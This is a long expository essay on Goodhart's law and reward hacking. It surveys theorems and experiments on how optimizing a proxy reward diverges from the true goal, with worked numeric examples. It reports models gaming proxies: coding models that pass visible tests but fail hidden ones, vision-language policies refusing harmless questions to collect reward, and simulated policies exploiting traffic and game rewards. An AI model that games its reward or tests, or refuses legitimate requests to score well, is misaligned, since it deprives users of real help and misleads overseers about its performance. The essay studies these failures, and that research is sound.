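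John and colleagues reply that no system has a single correct goal, and that a proxy can be called a failure only after specifying a regulator, a goal and an agent. They agree that some goals should be abandoned, but think blaming goals in general goes too far, since an imperfect proxy can still help people approach an ideal they will never reach. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because someone who picks the goal after seeing the outcome can describe almost any case as a success or a failure. A fair test has to fix the goal in advance, which is easier for software with a stated purpose than for a bird.

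### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes the mechanism in more detail, distinguishing four ways that optimizing a proxy can separate it from the goal. John and colleagues relate this account to their own theory.

*Regressional* Goodhart needs only random error. Suppose an exam score is the sum of ability and luck, both measured from their averages. If the two are independent and normally distributed with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_L^2$, the expected ability of a student with score $u$ is

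$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid u] = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_L^2}\,u.$$

If luck varies as much as ability, students who score 20 points above the mean are, on average, only 10 points above it in ability. A college that admits the top scorers will find them less able than it expected from their scores, but still more able than students chosen at random. Stricter selection keeps raising expected ability here, but it may not if the distribution of luck has heavy tails.

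In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization moves behaviour out of the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. For instance, longer answers to a question may be better when lengths vary between one sentence and one page, but a hundred-page answer may not be better still.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone raises the proxy by an action that does not affect the goal. A rising barometer often precedes good weather, but moving the needle by hand won't stop a storm. Such an intervention breaks a correlation that held when people only observed the proxy.

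*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. Once they know which measure matters, they have a reason to produce it for their own benefit. The rat farmers of Hanoi are an example.

None of these definitions specifies who or what produced the proxy. A careless clerk and a reward model fitted to inconsistent judgments can both introduce random error, and written rules and reward models can both fail in cases unlike those they were based on. Testing whether the source predicts the type of failure is therefore not circular, as it would be if the failure labels already included the source.

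The classification does not rule out a connection between a proxy's source and how it fails. Predicting that learned rewards fail on outputs far from their training data amounts to predicting that they are especially prone to the extremal variant. Testing this would require counting how often each variant occurs under each source, and the classification does not include those frequencies.

### What happens to a feature that the proxy leaves out

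Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more specific result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* restates the theorem and examines its implications. The model represents the world as $n$ numerical features, such as the well-being of different people. True utility may depend on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and a cost function determines which combinations are feasible.

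The theorem assumes that the cost function is continuous and increases with every feature, and that the proxy score increases with every feature the proxy includes. If optimization converges to a state with the highest proxy score possible within the cost limit, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum but some feature it omits is above its lowest value. Lowering that feature slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy's value, so it was not at its maximum.

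An example from Neth has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the affordable states satisfy

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20,\qquad x \ge 0,\quad y \ge 0.$$

Each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. True utility is highest when the budget is split equally, so that $2^x = 2^y = 10$. Both features are then about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. The proxy is highest when $y=0$ and $2^x=19$, where happiness and true utility are both about 4.25.

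Suppose the world starts at $(3,3)$, which costs 16 of the available 20. An optimizer could first spend the unused budget on happiness and then begin to sacrifice beauty:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True utility rises while budget remains and falls once happiness can grow only by reducing beauty. The last step gives up one unit of beauty for about 0.08 units of happiness. A finite budget, an omitted feature and persistent optimization are enough to cause this overoptimization, without random error or an adversary.

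The theorem covers only where the optimizer ends up, not its path or how long it takes to get there. Someone who stops early may never see the harm, although a different path from $(3,3)$ could lower true utility from the first step.

### When the omission does harm

A feature missing from the proxy can also fall to its lowest value without doing harm. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is $x+y\le5$, true utility is $x+2y$ and the proxy is $y$. With lower bounds of zero, the proxy is highest at $(0,5)$, where true utility is 10. No other state within the budget does better, because a unit of $y$ uses as much of the budget as a unit of $x$ and adds twice as much true utility. The theorem therefore implies that optimizing the proxy is bad only if a further condition holds.

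Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For every level of true utility, the states that reach that level and satisfy the cost limit must form a closed and bounded set. This means nobody can keep lowering one feature forever and make up for it with others without exceeding the cost limit or falling below the chosen level. The condition does not depend on the features' lower bounds. If Compactness holds and some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough, optimizing any proxy eventually pushes true utility to or below any given level, however low.

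Neth first objects that this condition is too weak, because real features may not be able to fall that far. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness. But if the world starts at $(2,2)$, true utility is 4, and fully optimizing the proxy raises it to about 4.25. That is less than it could have been but still an improvement, because beauty can't drop below zero.

The second objection is that Compactness is also too strong. It excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. For instance, one can replace $x+y$ with

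$$\sigma(x+y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states exactly as before, and the optimizer still abandons beauty and still ends up far from the best state. Compactness no longer holds, however, so it can't be what makes proxy optimization fail.

Neth replaces it with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one missing feature above its lowest value. Fully optimizing the proxy drives all the missing features to their lowest values, so it can't reach the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some missing feature starts above its lowest value, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lowest is worse than the starting state. Full optimization then leaves the world worse off than no optimization would.

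Both conditions hold in the example that starts at $(3,3)$, since no feasible state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25. From $(2,2)$, only Minimal Balance holds. Neth also measures the loss against two baselines. In both examples, optimizing the proxy leaves true utility about 2.40 below that of the best feasible state. Compared with the starting point, it lowers true utility by 1.75 from $(3,3)$ but raises it by 0.25 from $(2,2)$.

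Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem establishes that the missing features end at their lowest values, and the condition adds that this outcome is worse than the start. The condition is still useful because it identifies what one would have to know about a real case, namely how much the missing features matter and how well off the world already is. A university department that counts publications would ask whether a large number of insignificant papers could ever be better than its present output. It could answer without knowing whether the dean or an algorithm chose the measure.

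One remedy Neth considers also doesn't depend on the proxy's source. People can optimize the proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. But they need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, which is difficult if the harm is delayed or something else is also changing the outcome.

### Proxies that no behaviour can exploit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study proxies that leave features out, while Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem about any pair of reward functions. A pair is *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected value of one reward while lowering that of the other. When all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning policies that may choose actions at random, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or the two rank every policy identically. A constant reward gives no guidance for choosing a policy, and a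 proxy that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does is hardly a simplification.

The rule that rewards the cleaning robot for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen was safe for an owner who values all three equally, but only because the robot had to pick a definite set of rooms. The rule is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. If it always cleans the attic and the kitchen, the proxy is 1 and the true value is 2. If it always cleans the attic, cleans the bedroom half the time and never cleans the kitchen, both are 1.5 on average. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the owner.

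The general result has a geometric explanation. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. Unless two reward functions share the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. The optimizer can make that change when all stochastic policies are available, but it may not be able to when it must choose from a finite list. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist for finite lists.

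The robot's reward function and its author are the same in both versions of the example. Only the range of available behaviours changes, and that is enough to make a safe proxy hackable. This supports the view that capability matters more than source, although it shows only that such a failure is possible.

### Large models and compressed goals

The Proxy Compression Hypothesis (2026) applies the same view to large models. Human goals have many dimensions, and a reward compresses them into a much simpler signal. This loses some of what people care about, so outputs of very different value can receive similar scores. A policy with a wide range of possible outputs can then find ones that score highly but sacrifice what the signal omits. The lost information matters more as the policy becomes more expressive and the optimization stronger.

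The hypothesis applies to reward models, written rubrics and unit tests, since each turns a complicated judgment into a score. Neth gives two reasons to expect particular trouble with AI systems: developers often train them under very strong optimization pressure, and wide deployment multiplies the harm from any one failure.

Compressing a goal into different proxies can lose different parts of it. Unit tests may not measure whether code is readable, while a reward model may capture readability but conflate it with length. Both signals are simpler than the goal, so the hypothesis predicts that both are vulnerable, but predicting what a policy will do with them requires knowing what each has lost.

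### Equal losses, opposite failures

In the happiness and beauty example, suppose one proxy measures only happiness and another measures only beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to both. Fully optimizing the first leads to $(4.25, 0)$, a world with happiness but no beauty, while fully optimizing the second leads to $(0, 4.25)$, the reverse. The two proxies fail in opposite ways even though the pressure, the range of feasible states and the loss of true utility are the same.

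A theorem that failure can occur under any source therefore does not show that the failure takes the same form under each. The two outcomes here differ because of the error structure, and the theorem takes that structure as a premise by specifying which features the proxy leaves out. Knowing the pressure, capability and shift can't tell us which features those are, but knowing the source might, if people who write rules tend to leave out different features than models fitted to data do.

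## How the structure of a proxy's errors enters the mathematics

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the outcome depends on which features the proxy leaves out. In a second group of results, it depends on how often the proxy is wrong, by how much and on which outputs. These results treat an output's proxy score $U$ as the sum of its true value $V$ and an error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. An output that scores $u$ has an expected true value of $u/2$, by the formula for ability and luck in an exam. Expected true value therefore rises with the score, so no amount of pressure causes overoptimization.

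### Light and heavy tails

This reassuring result depends on how rare large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution. Fewer than 1 percent of normal outcomes that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. But if the chance of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-3}$, a heavy-tailed power law, more than half of the outcomes above 4 are also above 5.

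The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the heaviness of the error's tail matters. When two normally distributed quantities add up to a large total, both are usually fairly large, because each further unit of either one is harder to get than the last. With heavy tails, each further unit is easier to get, so a large total usually comes from one extreme value. If the error has the much heavier tail, that extreme value is almost always the error, and the selected outputs are no better than average.

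*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases of selecting only the outputs with the highest proxy scores, as the selection becomes ever stricter. It assumes that the proxy's error is independent of the true value.

| True value | Error | Expected true value under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
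| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail | Eventually falls |

They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. The harm in the third row arises because power-law errors above a high threshold exceed it, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose they exceed it by 40 percent on average, and an output needs a score of 11 to be selected. An output worth 1 needs an error of at least 10, so the selected ones score 15 on average. A worthless output needs an error of at least 11, so the selected ones score 15.4 on average. Among the selected outputs, the worthless ones therefore tend to score higher, and stricter selection favours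 them.

Error structure also affects when harm begins. When the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that a proxy with a 0.99 correlation to the goal may do harm once people select more strictly than the top 14 percent. In one case where the goal and the errors both have power-law tails, harm begins only when people select about one output in four million.

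Heavy-tailed errors can come from an ordinary-looking mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm shows them. Their proxy was the user's satisfaction, calculated correctly except that it underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a 0.8 correlation with true satisfaction. Yet the candidate that the proxy ranked highest had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

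### Errors that depend on the true value

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. In their first case, the true value and the error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For a high threshold $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With equal variances and no covariance, the fraction is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which makes $a+c$ positive whatever the covariance, so stricter selection keeps raising the true value. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected outputs still falls towards zero, but they call this *benign* because the goal keeps improving.

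Other kinds of dependence do more damage, even with light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true value is standard normal and the proxy's errors average zero at every true value. The proxy makes errors, with a variance of 4, only on outputs whose true value is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre outputs, so extreme selection ends with a true value of at most 1.

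Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case combines heavy-tailed errors with a goal that can't fall below zero, and the largest errors tend to occur on the worst outputs. As the selection threshold $m$ rises, the expected true value falls toward zero roughly as $m^{-(b-1)}$, where $b$ is larger when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 10, the expected true value is about 0.01 for $b=3$ and 0.001 for $b=4$. The lighter tail does more harm in this example, so the rule that heavier tails are worse depends on the error being independent of the true value.

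El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a still worse case. The error has the same mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thicker for worse outputs. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the expected true value falls toward minus infinity. Checking only the error's mean and variance at each level would not reveal the problem.

### One bad output in a thousand

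Many of these results describe what happens in the limit. A small example shows how much error structure can matter with a finite number of samples.

Suppose the true values of a language model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, and a proxy gives each output its true value as its score, except for one output in 1,000, which has a true value of 0 but scores 10. An engineer draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called *best-of-n*.

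If the sample contains one of these faulty outputs, the engineer will almost certainly choose it, because ordinary outputs hardly ever score 10. The result is then worth 0. Otherwise the engineer gets the best of $n$ ordinary outputs, whose expected value we can call $m_n$. So, to a very close approximation,

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = 0.999^{\,n}\, m_n.$$

At $n=100$, $m_n$ is about 2.51 and the chance of drawing no faulty output is about 0.905, so the expected true value is 2.27. At $n=1{,}000$, $m_n$ rises to 3.24, but the chance of drawing no faulty output falls to 0.368, so the expected true value is only 1.19. The expected true value peaks at around 130 samples.

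Suppose another proxy has no such false positives but wrongly rejects a random 30 percent of outputs. The engineer then gets the best of roughly $0.7n$ outputs.

| Samples drawn | No errors | 1 in 1,000 falsely scores 10 | 30% wrongly rejected at random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.19 | 3.14 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.00 | 3.76 |

The proxy with random rejections makes 300 times as many mistakes as the proxy with rare false positives. It is the worse choice at 10 samples, but at 10,000 the engineer loses less than 3 percent of the attainable value with it and all of it with the other proxy. A random rejection only wastes a sample, but selection favors high-scoring false positives.

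It matters that the rejections are random. If the proxy rejected the *best* 30 percent of outputs instead, the error rate would be the same and all the errors would still be false negatives, but the expected true value could never exceed about 0.52, however many samples the engineer drew.

The rare false positives would also be hard to notice beforehand. That proxy has a correlation of about 0.95 with true value, and an engineer who checked 100 random outputs would miss them nine times in ten.

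### Distance from the starting policy

Engineers penalize a policy's distance from its starting point, the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of the training formula, partly to prevent overoptimization. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single prompt is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the starting policy give to output $y$. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical, and large if the new policy often produces outputs that the old one almost never did. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The hope is that a reward model will be accurate on outputs like those the starting policy produces.

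How far a policy moves does not by itself show how vulnerable it is to the proxy's errors. With 10,000 samples, best-of-n moves the policy about 6.9 nats under the proxy with rare false positives, and the outputs become worthless. Under the proxy with random rejections, the policy moves farther, about 8.2 nats, without that result.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an even simpler counterexample. A model produces three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the proxy scores the second 1 and the others 0. One policy shifts towards the first output, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Its divergence from the model is 0.280 nats, but the proxy's average overestimate falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy raises the second output's probability to 0.4. Its divergence is only 0.013 nats, but the average overestimate rises to 0.4.

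Keeping the KL divergence small can still limit the damage if a proxy's errors are bounded. Wahi notes that when the errors all lie within a range of width $M$, the average error can change by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For example, with a range of width 1 and a divergence of 0.02 nats, it can change by at most 0.1. If $M$ is infinite, the bound is useless.

Kwa and colleagues show how badly a KL penalty can then fail. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-2}$. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time raises the average error by more than 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces those once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average error by more than 10, with a divergence below 0.0002 nats. By comparison, raising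 the average of a standard normal reward by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward under the starting policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an average reward as high as you like while diverging from the starting policy as little as you like. If the errors cause the heavy tail and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy may be no more useful than the starting one, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. But if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

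The heavy-tailed result shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow in ordinary training. The optimization method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$, so it can't make a one-in-a-trillion output common without an enormous number of samples.

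Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that output the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence, so the search did not find the high reward at low divergence that the theorem describes.

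This evidence is only suggestive. Light-tailed rewards make light-tailed errors likely but do not guarantee them, and nobody can search all possible sequences. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who measured overoptimization in learned reward models. That should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because outputs that reward models overrate may also have features that people dislike. They add that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier-tailed errors.

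### The shape of the curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as best-of-n and similar methods select more strongly for proxy score. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which one occurs depends on how true reward varies with proxy score. If true reward increases with proxy score among low-scoring outputs but decreases among high-scoring ones, stronger selection first raises the true reward and then lowers it.

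They produced this rise and fall in the true reward by applying best-of-n to 60,000 responses from a small language model to a single prompt. Their proxy matched the true reward everywhere except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward, but this also requires that average true reward change direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. The example with one faulty output in 1,000 breaks this condition. Ordinary outputs worth more than 10 would outrank the faulty ones, but they occur only about once in $10^{23}$ draws. The expected true value therefore rises until about 130 samples, falls almost to zero by 10,000, and would eventually rise again. Capping true value at 20 would make it bounded without removing either turn. The engineer could never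 draw enough samples to reach the second rise, so behavior in the limit can reveal little about practice.

Wahi shows how moving a proxy's error to different outputs can change the shape of the true reward curve. The example compares two proxies, using the same model, true rewards and selection method (best-of-n). The model has five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. The first proxy overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4 percent of what the model produces. As n increases, the true reward rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. The second proxy overrates a worthless output that the model produces half the time, and the true reward falls from the start.

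### What the source would have to predict

The true value may therefore rise, level off or collapse at the same optimization pressure, depending on how errors are distributed. The proxy's source isn't a variable in these theorems either. If hand-written and learned proxies had the same joint distribution of true value and error over the same outputs, best-of-n would give the same expected result with both.

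The source of a proxy therefore matters if it helps predict how large the proxy's errors can get, whether they fall on bad outputs, or how often a policy produces the outputs that trigger them. The theorems can't establish whether it does.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know an error's tail in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow in any of the many respects a proxy doesn't measure. The theorems alone don't support that default, because they cover particular distributions and include both favourable and harmful cases. But if Maier and colleagues are right that the tail can't be known directly, a proxy's source would be worth knowing even as a rough clue to it.

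The source may not provide such a clue, because whether errors can grow without limit depends partly on the proxy's format. A person can write a script that only passes or fails code, or a game score that keeps rising as long as a boat circles a lagoon. Tails may also differ within a single source. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a selection method that estimates the tail of the reward distribution separately for each prompt.

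El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a possibility that they call speculative. If a proxy's scores can't rise above some limit, a huge overestimate is possible only when the true value is extremely low. The tail of the error would then depend mainly on how bad the outcomes of a task can be, so hand-written and learned proxies for the same task should have similar tails. The source view, by contrast, predicts that their errors will differ even when the task and the policy are the same.

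## Do hand-written and learned proxies fail alike as optimization increases?

If a proxy's source makes no difference, a hand-written formula and a model fitted to human judgments should fail in much the same way as optimization increases, and graphs of the true goal against optimization pressure or policy capability should have similar shapes. Researchers have measured such curves for both kinds of proxy. In both cases, the true goal often improves at first and then declines, but the curves differ in how suddenly the decline comes and in whether more capable policies make it worse.

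### A smooth curve for learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the curve for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments cost too much to collect at every stage of training, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It picked the better response from each pair produced by a language model. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. In their main experiments, each small model learned from 90,000 comparisons. The small model's score was the proxy, and the gold model's score represented the true goal.

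They increased the pressure either with best-of-n or with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The gold score then followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

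The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate of early improvement, and $\beta$ determines how fast that improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

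Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. But they proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for only up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curve changed gradually as the proxy improved. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was weaker. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is where a learned proxy should fail on the source view. They inferred this from the shape of the curve and did not examine the responses to test it.

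The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are only weak evidence about capability in general. Gao and colleagues add that neither policy was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for policies that are.

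*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the true goal, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that best-of-n reached with each reward model. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0 percent. On either formula, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of comparisons.

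### Sudden drops with hand-written rewards

Pan and colleagues tested their nine hand-written proxies in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They mostly trained policies of different sizes and compared the finished results, rather than following a single policy as it moved away from its starting point. The largest policies had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

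In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell abruptly once policies passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*. In the traffic simulation, small policies let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies held the car on the ramp, which raised average speed but lengthened commute time.

In the COVID simulation, the proxy included public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger policy models imposed restrictions earlier, before many signs of infection were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but a real government might have faced unrest.

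In the fifth failure, unlike the others, the true reward fell without a sudden change. The proxy, which was for insulin treatment, included the patient's health risk but left out the cost of treatment. Because hand-written proxies in the same study failed both with and without a sudden change, it is hard to treat abruptness as a sign of a proxy's source.

Capability sometimes helped, too. One Riverraid proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was the game score. Larger policies generally flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. (Some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.)

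Pan and colleagues also varied aspects of capability other than model size. More precise control of the cars' acceleration left the traffic proxy roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more accurate information about infections tended to lower the true reward slightly. When they trained one Riverraid policy for longer on a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose and then fell. They do not list that proxy among the five failures, so whether a proxy counts as failing can depend on what the experimenter increases.

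### Proxies that nobody wrote or fitted

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated their proxies at random. For each small decision problem, such as crossing a grid to reach a corner, they drew two reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then computed policies for each proxy at different levels of optimization pressure, from nearly random behaviour to almost exclusive pursuit of the proxy. Across 30,400 data points, 19.3 percent of the experiments showed the true reward rising and then falling as the pressure increased.

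Their explanation uses the same geometry as Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which represents each reward function as a direction in a space of possible behaviours. Suppose a warehouse robot works a six-minute shift, and a delivery takes two minutes while a scan takes one. The true goal is deliveries, but the proxy gives one point for each delivery and one for each scan.

The robot starts with one delivery and one scan and is idle for the other three minutes. The most direct way to raise the proxy is to increase both equally until the robot makes two deliveries and two scans, which fills the shift. After that, the proxy can rise only if the robot replaces each delivery with two scans. Full optimization ends with six scans and no deliveries, so the true reward rises from 1 to 2 and then falls to 0.

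Now suppose the proxy gives three points for a delivery. Replacing a delivery with two scans would lose a point, so once the shift is full the robot replaces scans with deliveries. It ends with three deliveries, the most it can make, and the true reward never falls.

Karwowski and colleagues measure how far a proxy differs from the true reward by the angle between their directions. In the robot example, the angle is 45 degrees for the harmful proxy and about 18 degrees for the harmless one. When the angle is small, the true reward is less likely to fall when optimization reaches a limit on what the policy can do. More optimization makes a fall more likely because the policy reaches more of these limits.

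Many of the random proxies produced the familiar rise and fall, even though they had no author who could overlook something and no training data that could be unrepresentative. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't require any particular source. The figure of 19.3 percent is less informative because it depends on which problems the experimenters chose and how they mixed the rewards.

The source could still matter if it affects the angle. If hand-written rewards tended to have larger angles than learned ones, they would fail more often under the same pressure. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that someone might estimate a learned reward's angle from the learning method and the amount of data. They also calculate when to stop optimizing if the angle has a known upper limit. Stopping at that point prevented every fall in their experiments, but it sacrificed between 10 and 44 percent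 of the reward on average, depending on the problem.

### Do larger policies do more harm?

Policy size hardly affected overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and in Pan and colleagues' it often made matters worse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, larger policies did better. The experimenters trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and to refuse the risky ones. They compared three written rewards. The first scored only whether the model refused or answered. The second added points for words that also appeared in a reference answer, and the third added points for naming things in the image and subtracted points for unsupported words. A much larger model judged what percentage of responses were reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless question:

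| Policy size (parameters) | Refusal or answer only | Plus reference words | Plus image words |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

People wrote all three formulas, yet at 2 billion parameters the second reward led to 40 percent less hacking than the first. Someone who knew only that the rewards were hand-written could not have predicted that difference. Increasing the model's size did not fully fix the problem. With the first reward, the judge still rated the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than those from before reinforcement learning in 54.9 percent of cases.

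The point values in the first reward may explain why size helped. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. In the training set without ambiguous cases, 234 of the 649 questions were risky. Ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition, a policy that can't tell risky questions from harmless ones averages a gain of 0.12 points per question by always refusing and a loss of 0.12 by always answering. A policy that can tell them apart averages a gain of 2.04 by always choosing correctly. Training on this reward therefore pushes a weak policy towards refusing everything, whereas a strong one gains more by refusing only the risky questions.

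This explanation comes from calculating rewards, and the cause was not measured, but it would help reconcile the results. On the highway, the behaviour that scored best was harmful, and only the larger policies found it. Here, the best-scoring decisions are the right ones, and smaller policies may fail to reach them. The effect of capability would then depend on whether the behaviour that scores best on the proxy is harmful or right.

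Other recent results are also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding models' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones had smaller gaps between the two scores, though every model had some gap. But in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. Its hacking measure was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion.

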